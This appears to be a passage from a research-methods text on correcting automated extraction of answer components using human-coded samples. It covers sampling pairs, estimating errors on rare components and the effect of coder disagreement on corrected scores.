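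To correct a distance, people must code both answers in the pair. If coders read 40 of the 400 pilot answers chosen at random, they would complete only about eight same-prompt pairs, compared with 20 if the researcher samples pairs instead. For alpha, the expected disagreement must be corrected separately, using human-coded lists from different dilemmas. Those lists need no further extraction, but people still have to match the items across lists unless coders have already assigned codes to them.

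Errors on rare components are hard to correct. If 2% of answers mention future generations, a sample of 120 answers will contain about two or three of them, too few to estimate how often the extractor misses this component. With open-ended lists, some components might not appear in the human-coded sample. Using broader categories makes the correction more stable but loses detail.

The correction also treats human coding as the truth, so it estimates the score the researcher would have found if the same coders had read every answer, inconsistencies included. If two people's lists for the same answer overlap by only 0.70, two identical answers would appear to differ when different people code them. Having one person code both answers removes some of that noise, but it can hide a real difference if that person reads both the same way out of habit. It is safer to have two people code every answer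 in the sample and use the lists they agree on after discussion. The overlap between their original lists should appear next to the corrected score, because if two coders of a single answer overlap by only 0.70, the same overlap between runs may reflect coder disagreement rather than a difference between the answers.
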